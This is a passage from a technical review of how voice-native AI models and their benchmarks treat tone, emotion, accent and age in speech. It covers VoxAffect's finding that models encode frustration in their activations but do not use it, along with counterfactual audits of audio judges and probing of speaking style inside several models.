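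*VoxDialogue* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 attributes of the sound in about 4,500 conversations. In its examples, a sad user who asks for a film recommendation gets a comforting film, and a user with a British accent hears "timetable" instead of "schedule". A man who asks about smartphones hears "Certainly, Sir!" and is told that the phone is "perfect for business tasks". GPT-4 scored replies from 1 to 5, with 1 for a relevant reply that does not reflect the attribute. A good film recommendation would therefore get the lowest score if it ignored the user's sadness.

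In *S2S-Arena*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) hold that tone should change the response to some requests but not others. At their first level, a user asks what could be causing a headache, and the right answer does not depend on tone. At the second, a child asks how to plan a rainy day, and the advice should suit a child. At the third, a user asks for a particular delivery, such as a tongue twister at three speeds. At the fourth, a cheerful user asks the system to translate a message, and the translation should also sound cheerful.

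Only 81 of the 1,243 recordings are at the first level. The judges also compare two systems' replies to the same recording, so the benchmark can't show whether a system would change its advice about the headache if the user sounded frightened.

| Benchmark | What varies in the speech | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues | Speed, volume, pitch, accent, age | A good answer to the written question |
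| SD-Eval, Ao and colleagues | Emotion, accent, age, background sound | A good reply that also suits the speaker or setting |
| VoxDialogue, Cheng and colleagues | 12 attributes, including gender, emotion and volume | A relevant reply that reflects the attribute |
| S2S-Arena, Jiang and colleagues | Depends on the level | A better spoken reply than another system's |

Suppose an Australian asks how long to boil an egg. A plain, correct answer could get full marks under VoiceBench's rules. SD-Eval's judge would also check for Australian slang, and the answer would score 1 on VoxDialogue's scale if nothing in it reflected the accent.

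The best argument for adaptation is that delivery can be part of the message. *Benchmarking Open-ended Audio Dialogue Understanding for Large Audio-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Really!?", which expresses different intentions with different intonations. A system that ignores the intonation misses some of what the speaker meant. This argument does not support replying in Australian slang to someone with an Australian accent, because the accent is not a request for it. *TELEVAL* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, nevertheless tests whether systems adapt to a user's dialect without being asked.

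### Whether one cue should predict the answer

A formal definition of a shortcut might settle which cues a system may use. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a strict one for language tasks. They argue that in a task that requires understanding, no single feature should give any information about the right answer on its own. If xᵢ is a feature and y is one of two possible answers, their condition is

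p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5.

For example, a film review that contains "amazing" is usually positive, but a reviewer can write "It's amazing that anyone finished watching this." A competent reader works out the sentiment from how the words combine. Gardner and colleagues use the term "competency problem" for a task that meets the condition for every feature.

Real data rarely meet this condition. In their model, people building a dataset reject a share r of the examples in which a cue appears with an unexpected label, and draw replacements. An example containing the cue then has the expected label with probability 1/(2 − r). If they reject half, the probability is 1/1.5, or 67%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this figure, but it makes the bias easier to detect.

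The condition is too strict for deciding which cues a working system may use. In the invented telephone line for people who live alone, the operators want every crying caller to reach a human responder. The probability of escalation given crying is therefore 1, and no choice of test calls can lower it to 0.5. Crying would count as a spurious cue even though the operators' policy makes it decisive. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately. They want to test whether a machine understands language, so it makes sense to remove easy clues.

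### Informativeness and invariance

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that the definition combines two questions. The first is whether a cue is informative, meaning that it helps predict the answer. The second is whether the right answer is invariant to the cue, meaning that it stays the same when only the cue changes.

A cue can help predict the right answer even when changing the cue wouldn't change that answer. Suppose that of 100 restaurant reviews, 40 praise pizza, 10 criticise pizza, 10 praise sushi and 40 criticise sushi. A review that mentions pizza is positive 80% of the time, but changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the review positive. A model that relies on the word "pizza" will do badly in a city where people prefer sushi.

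A word can also affect the sentiment of a review without predicting it by itself. Suppose the reviews are divided equally between "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing". Half the reviews with "wasn't" are positive, and so are half the reviews with "delicious", but changing either word reverses the sentiment.

Tone can work in the same way. If sarcasm always reverses a "yes" or a "no", and all four combinations of word and tone are equally common, tone alone doesn't help predict whether someone accepts an invitation. A developer who checked only tone might discard a cue that is needed to interpret the answer.

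Counting examples is enough to measure informativeness, but invariance requires a judgement about what would happen if the cue changed. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the right answer often depends on features that researchers call spurious, so a model should not ignore them.

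### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the idea of invariance into a condition that a system can meet or fail. Let Z be the property that should not matter, such as tone of voice, and let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A system f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

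f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, apart from cases with zero probability. If someone asks "What is seven times eight?" angrily or calmly, X(angry) and X(calm) are the two recordings, and the system's answer has to be the same for both.

An answer can be invariant to tone and still be wrong. A program that answers "56" to every question is perfectly invariant, so a test of invariance needs to be paired with a test of accuracy. A cascade can also be invariant without detecting tone at all.

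The tester also has to decide which part of the response f represents. The replies "56" and "I know this is frustrating, but it's 56" are different outputs if f is the complete wording, but the same output if f is only the number. Defining f as the factual answer removes some of the conflict between the benchmarks, because a system can then keep its facts constant and still adapt how it delivers them.

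Keeping everything else the same is harder than the notation makes it look, because tone can affect content. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer and more detailed review, which other customers find more helpful. An angry customer might likewise describe a fault in more detail, and a system should use those details even if it ignores the anger. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide which of these dependencies are spurious.

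### An angry question, a sarcastic yes and a child's bet

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the answer stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the answer and checks that it does. It is sometimes difficult to choose between them.

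A speaker's anger cannot change whether an equation has a solution, so a system should give the same answer whether the question is asked calmly or angrily. This holds even if anger predicts the answer in the training data, for example because frustrated students mostly ask about equations that have no solution. An invariance test would check whether the answer stays the same. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* includes 95 mathematics problems in calm and frustrated voices, which would suit such a test. Whether the explanation should also stay the same depends on the system's role. A tutor might reasonably slow down for a frustrated student, while an examiner should treat everyone alike.

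A person who says "Sure, I'd love to spend Saturday counting tins" with obvious sarcasm has not agreed to volunteer. The delivery changes the meaning, so this case calls for a sensitivity test. But not every mocking or irritated "yes" is a refusal. A customer who snaps "Yes, obviously, charge the card" after the third request for confirmation has agreed to pay. If the tone leaves real doubt, the system can ask again, which is usually better than enrolling the person or silently dropping them.

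A bet placed in a child's voice is the hardest case for the formal criteria. An adult who sounds like a child is still entitled to bet, so once the speaker's age is fixed, their voice doesn't change whether they are old enough. But the voice is evidence of age, and a betting company that ignored it would miss an obvious warning that the speaker may be underage.

Bell and Wang discuss a similar correlation, between the tide and how light it is at night. Both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, but the correlation is stable and can still be useful. Age affects the voice, so a child's voice is useful for the same reason.

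The problem goes away if the system outputs what the company should do instead of whether the caller is old enough. The company could require its agent to check the age of anyone who sounds like a child. The correct action would then depend on the caller's voice, even though whether the caller may bet does not. If the company has already verified the caller's identity and age, the same recording no longer requires a check.

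The table shows how the verdict on a system that ignores the voice depends on the rule.

| Request | Rule | Verdict on a system that ignores the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Angry mathematics question | Mood must not affect the answer | Correct |
| Sarcastic offer to volunteer | Confirm before enrolling anyone who sounds insincere | Wrong |
| Bet in a child's voice, age unknown | Check the age of anyone who sounds like a child | Wrong |
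| Bet in a childlike voice, speaker's age verified | Accept bets from verified adults | Correct |

Each rule is a norm that links a cue to an action, and testers need to set it before they see the results. Otherwise they can describe almost any result as a success. Suppose an assistant changes its action in 30 of 100 pairs of recordings that differ only in tone. One developer could advertise it as 70% robust and another as 30% adaptive. A usable norm also needs to state what to do when the cue is unclear. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* takes its answer keys from rules for the sectors where the agents work.

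Fixing a norm in advance makes a result interpretable, but the norm can still be a bad one. Ao and colleagues told their judge exactly what to look for in replies to accented speakers, but it is doubtful that people want an assistant to imitate their accent.

### Objections to inferring emotion and age

A stronger objection is that even sensible norms require a machine to infer something about a person from their voice, and the inference can be wrong, intrusive or discriminatory.

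A system that looks for something rare will often flag the wrong people. Suppose 10,000 people call a betting line, 100 of them are children, and an age detector flags 90 of the children and 5% of the 9,900 adults, which is 495 adults. If the line rejected everyone flagged, about 85% of the people it turned away would be adults.

The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, discusses lower accuracy for speakers of African American English. It argues that the deeper problem is models treating one culture's norm as an objective link between voice and emotion. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) points out that people also change how they speak to suit the listener and the setting. A fixed profile of a speaker can therefore be wrong even if it was once accurate.

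Current models do little to limit such inferences. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) asked models to infer private facts about speakers from their voices alone. Qwen3-Omni refused 0.26% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash identified the speaker's income group with 51.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing, which is accurate enough to invade privacy even though almost half the answers were wrong.

The best reply is that ignoring the voice can also do harm, as it would for the crying caller or for a customer being forced to transfer money. The damage from a mistaken inference depends on how the system uses it, and is much smaller when the system asks a question than when it refuses the caller. If the betting line asks the 585 flagged callers to prove their age, the 495 adults among them lose a minute or two instead of losing access.

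Responding to tone need not be discriminatory, because a system can respond to one property of the voice, such as fear, while ignoring another, such as accent. Testers could record the same frightened request in several accents and require the system to escalate all of them. Veitch and colleagues note that counterfactual invariance is equivalent to counterfactual fairness when the property that should not affect the output is a protected attribute such as race or sex. This standard is stricter than equal average treatment, because a bank's system could refer 10% of callers with each accent to other staff and still make decisions about individuals that would change if their accent did.

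These replies work well when the cue signals danger and the response is cautious, but the analysis is still intrusive. Some callers would not want a bank to analyse their emotions at all, however accurately. Even a well-meant question such as "You sound frightened, is someone with you?" could make things worse if the person forcing the customer to pay is listening. A discreet referral to trained staff would be safer.

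The case for guessing a user's gender or accent to personalise a reply is much weaker. Cheng and colleagues warn that relying too much on gender may reinforce stereotypes, although they also argue that ignoring it completely could make some replies less appropriate. Correctly addressing a user as "Sir" has little benefit, a mistake can be insulting, and users who want a particular form of address can ask for it.

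## Whether a system that ignores a tone has heard it

Suppose a voice assistant solves the same equation correctly for a calm student and an angry one. It may have detected the anger and rightly solved the equation the same way, or it may not have detected the anger at all. Both cases would produce the same result on a test that records only the answers.

Whether a system missed a tone or ignored it matters most when developers change the system. If an assistant never detected anger, its steady answers are no evidence of how a later version that detects more from the voice will behave. Most of the systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested could detect the distress they ignored. Two other studies from 2026 examine more closely where a response to tone fails.

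### Expression, perception and utilization

Luo, Lu and Salam based *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* on the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people judge things they cannot observe directly. Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer (2015) apply the model to voices in *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication*. An emotion affects measurable properties of the speaker's voice, such as pitch, loudness and tempo. Sound carries these cues to a listener, who combines them to infer the emotion. If the listener gets it wrong, the speaker's voice may not have expressed the emotion, noise may have masked the cues, or the listener may have misread them.

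Luo and colleagues measure three links in this chain. Expression is whether the recording contains the emotion, perception is whether the model reports it, and utilization is whether it changes the model's answers to a task. (Bänziger and colleagues use "utilization" for the listener's inference from the cues, which is closer to what Luo and colleagues call perception.)

The test began with 400 tasks from four benchmarks, covering exam questions, graduate-level science, mathematics and instructions such as "use only lowercase letters". A language model turned each task into a spoken script, then rewrote the script to sound impatient without changing the task. The researchers dropped 47 tasks because the rewrite lost something, such as the answer options. For each of the remaining 353, a synthesiser read both scripts in a neutral and a frustrated voice, using the same speaker. The resulting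 dataset, VoxAffect, has 1,412 clips.

Let w be the wording and v the voice, with 0 for neutral and 1 for frustrated. Expression is the average difference between the two voices in s, a score from emotion-recognition software:

E = average of s(w, 1) − s(w, 0) over all tasks and both wordings.

To measure perception, the researchers played each clip in a separate call and told the model to ignore the words and label the voice "neutral" or "frustrated". If p(w, v) is the share of clips that the model labels frustrated, its sensitivity to the voice and to the wording is

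S_voice = ½[p(0,1) − p(0,0) + p(1,1) − p(1,0)]

S_wording = ½[p(1,0) − p(0,0) + p(1,1) − p(0,1)].

MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, labelled 0.8% of clips as frustrated when both wording and voice were neutral, 1.6% when only the voice was frustrated, 60.2% when only the wording was, and 66.1% when both were. A frustrated voice therefore raised the rate by 0.8 points when the wording was neutral and by 5.9 points when the wording was frustrated. The model's sensitivity to the voice is the average of these two increases, about 3.4 points. Its sensitivity to the wording, calculated the same way, is 62 points.

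Utilization is the change in task accuracy, acc, when one cue becomes frustrated and the other stays neutral:

Δ_voice = acc(0,1) − acc(0,0)

Δ_wording = acc(1,0) − acc(0,0).

Luo and colleagues count frustration as perceived if sensitivity exceeds 10 points. They count behaviour as changed if accuracy moves by more than 5 points in either direction and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. This gives four regimes:

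| | Answers unchanged | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration perceived | Genuine robustness | Affect-driven drift |
| Frustration not perceived | Unperceived invariance | Unperceived sensitivity |

The 10-point threshold is based on human listeners, but any threshold between 3.4 and 40.6 points would put the eight models in the same regimes.

### Results for eight models

The frustration in the synthetic voice was mild. One emotion recogniser rated the frustrated version as more intense in 76% of pairs, but another classed 82% of the frustrated clips as neutral. Ten people listened to 15-second excerpts from 50 tasks with neutral wording. They heard frustration in 56% of the frustrated excerpts and 25% of the neutral ones, so they were right 65.3% of the time. All eight models scored between 48% and 50% on the same excerpts.

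The table gives results for the full clips. The first three columns show the percentage of clips each model labelled "frustrated", and the last two show changes in task accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Frustrated voice, neutral words | Neutral voice, frustrated words | Strong acted anger | Δ_voice | Δ_wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8 | 70.0 | 91.7 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
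| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 74.8 | 75.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.6 | 60.2 | 95.8 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 1.7 | 64.3 | 94.8 | +7.7 | +2.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.5 | 65.7 | 100.0 | −2.6 | −3.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 20.8 | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0 | 39.9 | 72.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| MiMo-Audio | 3.1 | 66.9 | 96.9 | −2.0 | −0.2 |

When the words were neutral, no model reported frustration in more than 3.1% of the frustrated voices. To check that the models could report any emotion from the voice alone, a control used actors speaking neutral sentences in a strongly angry or a neutral voice. Seven models labelled 73% to 100% of the angry clips frustrated, with no false alarms on the neutral ones. Muse Spark detected only 20.8% of the anger, so it has trouble with strong anger as well as mild frustration. For the other seven, the control rules out a general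 inability to detect emotion, but strong anger is much more obvious than the frustration in VoxAffect.

Frustrated wording often led the models to call a neutral voice frustrated. These labels were wrong, but they show that the models detected frustration in the words. People made the same mistake less often, with frustrated wording raising the share of excerpts they called frustrated by only 13 percentage points.

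Accuracy stayed about the same in nearly every case. Luo and colleagues conclude that all eight models are robust to frustrated wording, but that seven do not perceive a frustrated voice, so their stable accuracy with it does not count as robustness. The first conclusion is a little too strong, because not finding a large change does not rule one out. The confidence intervals for the effect of wording stay within 5 points of zero for five models, but extend further for Doubao (−7.8 to 0), Muse Spark and MiMo-V2.6-Flash.

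MiMo-V2.6-Flash is the exception on voice. With neutral wording, it got 36 tasks right only in the frustrated voice and 13 right only in the neutral one. This 7.7-point gain remained significant after correction for 24 comparisons, but disappeared when the wording was also frustrated. Luo and colleagues call this unperceived sensitivity because the model almost never labelled the voice frustrated. The cause is unknown and may not be emotion. The frustrated clips were often slightly faster and higher in pitch, which could have made some of the spoken notation easier for the model to process.

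### Traces of the voice inside two models

A model may contain information about a voice that does not appear in its answers. Luo and colleagues looked for such information in the two models in the study with publicly available weights. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The probes learned to tell the frustrated voice from the neutral one when the wording was neutral, and the researchers tested them on tasks not used in training.

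The frustrated clip was the shorter of the two in 234 of the 353 tasks, so a probe that simply picked the shorter clip would be right about 66% of the time. The researchers therefore calculated accuracy separately for tasks where the frustrated clip was shorter and tasks where it was longer, then averaged the two:

A = ½(A_shorter + A_longer).

A probe that used only length would score 1 on one group and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing.

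| Source of the activations | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder, middle layer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Last stage before the language model | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Language model, middle layer, while processing the audio | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Language model, last layer, where the answer begins | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| *18 acoustic measurements, no model* | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that both models encode the frustrated voice but that the information fades before they answer. The evidence for fading is good in MiMo-Audio. Most of the loss occurs when the system compresses the sound into a small set of codes for the language model, and by the time it answers, its score is indistinguishable from chance.

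For Qwen2.5-Omni, the confidence intervals for the encoder (0.62 to 0.73) and the answer (0.56 to 0.67) overlap, so the evidence for fading is weak. The score was still above chance where the answer begins, even though the model labelled none of the 353 frustrated voices as frustrated. Some information about the voice therefore reached that point without affecting the label. Other probing studies have found the same pattern for speaking style.

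The probes do not show that either model represents frustration as an emotion. Pitch, loudness, tempo and similar measurements separated the clips about as well as the encoders did. After the researchers removed the influence of those measurements and of clip length, probes on the middle of the language model still scored 0.66 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.59 for MiMo-Audio. The remaining signal could be frustration or some peculiarity of the synthesiser's two settings, and clips from a second synthesiser would help to decide which. The title's claim that models "hear" frustration is true only in the sense that their activations differ between the two voices.

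### When the words already sound frustrated

The voice had more effect on the labels when the words were frustrated too. Luo and colleagues measure this with an interaction:

I = [p(1,1) − p(1,0)] − [p(0,1) − p(0,0)].

For MiMo-V2.6-Pro this is 5.9 − 0.8 = 5.1 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 9.5. The researchers also selected the quarter of clip pairs in which the frustrated voice was most intense compared with the neutral one. In those pairs, averaged over all eight models, the frustrated voice raised the rate of "frustrated" labels by 5.4 points when the words expressed frustration and by 0.2 points when they were neutral. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models use the voice only once the words raise the possibility of frustration, which they call lexical gating.

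A simpler explanation is that the models add the two cues together and report frustration when the total passes a threshold. Neutral words usually leave the total too low for a mildly frustrated voice to change the label, while frustrated words bring many clips close enough to the threshold that the same voice can change it. The odds are consistent with this. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the frustrated voice multiplied the odds of a "frustrated" label by about 1.3 when the words were frustrated and by about 2 when they were neutral. The second figure is unreliable because it reflects an increase from three clips to six, but it gives no reason to think that neutral words stop the voice from having an effect.

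The acted anger is also evidence against strict gating. Its sentences were neutral, yet most models detected the emotion easily.

Luo and colleagues found that the effect of the voice under frustrated wording grew significantly with intensity in only three of the eight models. In those three, the least intense voices appeared to lower the rate of "frustrated" labels by 3 to 6 points. Neither explanation predicts this drop, which accounts for part of the growth.

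### Choosing a reply that suits the voice

In VoxAffect, the right answer never depends on the voice. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, studied the opposite case, where the same words call for a different reply when the voice changes. They tested audio-native models as judges of other speech systems. Such judges are in regular use; *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), for example, uses Gemini 3 Pro to compare pairs of spoken replies. A judge that relied on the transcript could reward systems for ignoring tone.

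There were already reasons to doubt these judges. *ParaS2S* (2025) found in preliminary tests that audio models tended to infer properties of the voice from the words, so it introduced a judge that extracts the transcript and the vocal style separately. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) had judges compare 5,175 pairs of clips on style, speaking rate, emphasis, age and gender. The judges were on average 32 percentage points behind human judgements and had particular trouble when the right answer was a tie.

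Miller and colleagues call their method a counterfactual audit. Each item has five parts,

E = (C, A⁰, A¹, R⁰, R¹),

where C is the transcript, A⁰ and A¹ are two recordings of the same words in different voices, and R⁰ and R¹ are the replies that suit them. In an invented example, someone says "My sister is moving back home" in a surprised or a sad voice. One reply shares the surprise and the other offers sympathy.

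In pairwise judgment, the judge gets one recording and both replies, and picks the better reply. If it ignores the voice, it will pick the same reply for both recordings and be right for exactly one of them, scoring 50%. In matching, the judge gets both recordings and both replies and pairs them up. Guessing also gives 50% here.

The single-turn test uses 189 sentences, each spoken in two synthetic voices. In the multi-turn test, the user's mood changes during a conversation. The table shows percent accuracy when the judge is prompted to attend to the tone of voice or, in conversations, to the point where the tone changes.

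| Judge | Single-turn, pairwise | Single-turn, matching | Multi-turn, pairwise | Multi-turn, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 54.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.1 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| *People (median)* | 63.0 | Not tested | 90.0 | Not tested |

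Gemini 3 Pro could usually pair the recordings with the replies, but it did much worse when it heard only one of them. Part of the gap is to be expected, because comparing two voices is easier than judging one. Signal detection theory, which models judgements as noisy evidence compared with a threshold, gives a rough idea of how much easier. If a judge has sensitivity d and no bias, and the noise is normally distributed, then

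pairwise accuracy = Φ(d/2), matching accuracy = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A judge with 65.3% accuracy in pairwise judgment should then reach about 71% in matching. Conversely, a judge that reaches 91.0% in matching should get about 83% in pairwise judgment. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's gap therefore needs another explanation.

The judge may often prefer one of the replies regardless of the voice, perhaps because it is more comforting. Matching cancels this preference because the judge has to use each reply once. Miller and colleagues found that the two replies were similar in sound quality, but their ratings for helpfulness, relevance, specificity and naturalness differed by an average of 0.4 to 0.7 on a five-point scale, which leaves some room for such a preference.

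The human results are a more serious problem for the single-turn test. Seven students from outside the study scored between 54% and 72%, and only three did significantly better than chance. One of the researchers judged 25 items and got them all right. The overall median was 63%, so Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as a typical listener in pairwise judgment. Some of its errors may come from unclear voices or from replies that would suit either voice. Its matching score shows that the recordings differ in ways that fit the intended replies, but nobody gave people the matching task, so people might have the same gap between the two tasks.

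Miller and colleagues also replaced the synthetic voices with recordings of human actors, and each model succeeded and failed in a very similar pattern. This suggests that the results are not peculiar to synthetic speech. It does not show that the emotions were clear, because the actors often failed to convey them unambiguously, which is why the researchers had switched to a synthesiser.

### Perception, response mapping and judgment

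A wrong choice of reply does not show what went wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore ran two further tests on each item. In the perception probe (P), the judge hears the recording and chooses between the names of two emotions. In the response-mapping probe (O), it reads the transcript with the correct emotion label and chooses between the replies. The final judgment (J) is the pairwise choice from the audio. Each result is a pass (1) or a fail (0), which gives eight possible outcomes:

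| P | O | J | Interpretation by Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails at every step |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Does not perceive the emotion |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Perceives the emotion but cannot choose a suitable reply |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Can do both steps but does not combine them |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Right by accident |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Right without perceiving the emotion |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Right without passing the response-mapping probe |
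| 1 | 1 | 1 | Reliable judgment |

A judge shows a "Potemkin failure" when it can do two steps separately but fails to combine them. This happened on 26% of single-turn items for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25% for Gemini 3 Flash and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o's main problem was instead identifying the emotion, which it did correctly only 59.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it had the correct emotion label, it chose the right reply 92.6% of the time.

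Lucky guesses inflate the rate of Potemkin failures, because every test is a choice between two options. Gemini 3 Pro passed the perception probe on 76.5% of items. If it either identified the emotion or guessed at random, it identified the emotion on 53% of items and guessed correctly on another 23.5%, so nearly a third of its passes were luck. When it passed both probes, it failed the final judgment 26% of the time. Lucky guesses alone could account for about 15 of those 26 percentage points.

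A test that relied on each model's own perception gives better evidence of a failure to combine the steps. Miller and colleagues asked each model for the emotion in a recording, added its answer, right or wrong, to the transcript, and had the same model choose a reply from the text alone. Accuracy still rose from 60.1% to 78.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 58.7% to 77.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 65.3% to 74.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. These models could often identify the emotion and act on it in two steps when they failed to do so in one. For GPT-4o, which was poor at identifying emotions, accuracy rose by only 2.3 points.

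### A mood that changes during a conversation

The multi-turn test has 500 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair have the same words up to the final reply and differ only in when the user becomes upset. In one pair, a user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant and the assistant can't find one. Later the user asks whether a guest house has clean bathrooms and gets a mixed answer. In one version the user sounds stressed from the failed restaurant search onward, and the right reply apologises for the failed search. In the other, the user stays cheerful until after the question about bathrooms, and the right reply apologises for the unclear answer.

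None of the 11 models that Miller and colleagues tested scored above 54.5% in pairwise judgment. The five people who took the test scored between 87.5% and 93.9%, so unclear recordings cannot explain the models' low scores. People also saw a transcript, but giving transcripts to five of the models did not close the gap.

The Gemini models had more trouble working out what had upset the user than hearing the emotion. With a prompt to look for a change of mood, they identified the emotion in 82% to 89% of the user's turns. When they were given the same prompt and a transcript with the correct emotion beside every turn, they knew exactly when the user became upset but still chose the right reply only 67% to 70% of the time. With the transcript but without the prompt, they chose correctly 51% to 55% of the time.

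Some of the items are contrived. In one, the right reply apologises for confusion over a train booking that the assistant had completed correctly. People could still choose it because the user became angry just after the booking. A model that searches for a plausible complaint before using the timing could understandably choose the wrong reply.

### Asking a model what it heard

Both studies rely partly on questions about the voice, and the form of a question affects the answer. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* distinguishes two kinds of bias. People who label one stimulus at a time may favour one label, especially if the task is hard, while people who choose between two stimuli may favour the first or the second.

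The models in VoxAffect strongly favored the label "neutral", so they could have been slightly sensitive to the frustrated voice without ever changing their label. To check this, Luo and colleagues played two models the neutral and frustrated versions of 100 tasks and asked which clip sounded more frustrated. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 50% of the time and MiMo-V2.6-Pro 53%. But Gemini chose the second clip in 94% of trials and MiMo in 77%, and biases this strong could easily have hidden a weak sensitivity.

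Rewording a question can also change a model's answers. *VocalGrad* (2026) asked models whether a property of a voice, such as pitch, increased or decreased during a clip. The wording of the question strongly affected how often Kimi-Audio gave each answer. A figure such as 3.1% therefore partly reflects how the question was worded. Luo and colleagues also tried a version with five labels instead of two. Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro still almost always answered "neutral", which suggests that the original pair of labels did not cause the result for those two models.

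In experiments on people, asking participants what they noticed or felt can change the result. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes a study in which cardiovascular responses to a provocation differed between people who rated their own anger and people who did not. With a model, researchers can ask about the voice in a separate call, as Luo and colleagues did, so that the question cannot affect the answer to the task.

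But a separate call only shows what the model can report when a prompt directs it to the voice, which may differ from what it registers while solving an equation. The linear probes have the same limitation, because Luo and colleagues recorded the activations while the models were answering the question about tone. That question should not affect the audio encoder, which processes the sound without the prompt, but it could affect the language model. Recording the activations while the models solve the tasks would show whether the information about tone is also there when the prompt doesn't ask about it.

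## Where tone is lost inside the model

Probes detected only weak signs of vocal frustration inside Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio, but the frustrated voices in VoxAffect were mild. Other researchers have traced more obvious vocal differences, such as whispering and laughter, from the audio input to the model's answer.

Each of the three main parts of a typical audio-native model can lose tone in its own way:

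- The audio encoder may discard tone in its deeper layers. Many encoders derive from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which has to produce the same transcript for a shout and a whisper.
- The projector, the adapter between the encoder and the language model, usually receives only the encoder's last layer. It can't pass on anything that the last layer lacks, and it may lose more detail itself.
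- The language model may let the information fade from one layer to the next, or carry it to the last layer without letting it affect the answer.

The right repair depends on where the loss occurs. A better encoder would not help a model that already ignores what its encoder delivers.

### Speaking style in four models

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru and colleagues traced speaking style through four open models: the Whisper-large-v2 encoder, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma. The Whisper encoder was the baseline because it was trained only for transcription. Qwen2-Audio answers in text, while Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma can also generate speech. The recordings came from Expresso, a dataset in which four speakers say the same sentences in seven styles (confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered), so the style cannot be inferred from the words.

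The researchers first compared styles using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly a layer arranges two sets of inputs. Let each row of X hold a layer's activations for one happy clip, and the same row of Y those for the whispered version of the same sentence. After subtracting the average of each column,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the layer arranges the sentences identically in both styles, apart from rotation and scale, and 0 means that the two arrangements are unrelated.

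High CKA is not evidence that a layer has lost the style. In Whisper, CKA stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 at every layer, yet a linear probe identified a clip's style from the encoder's representations with up to 83.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 14.3%. Both results are possible because CKA subtracts the average from each set of representations before comparing them. If whispering moved every sentence's representation by the same distance in the same direction, the subtraction would remove that shift and CKA would be 1, but a probe could still identify every whispered clip.

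The researchers trained the probes on three speakers and tested them on the fourth. The table shows probe accuracy by stage, in percent. The last row shows how often the model itself named the style correctly.

| Stage | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, best layer | 83.5 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Projector | None | 78.5 | 81.3 | None |
| First layer after the encoder and projector | None | 78.5 | 81.2 | 57.2 |
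| Middle layer | None | 79.1 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Last layer | 81.6 | 78.7 | 73.6 | 59.5 |
| *Model's own answer* | None | 19.7 | 53.7 | 22.6 |

Accuracy drops by only about four points at the projectors. In Qwen2-Audio, CKA fell from about 0.95 to 0.60 at the projector while probe accuracy hardly changed, so the projector rearranged the information about style without removing much of it.

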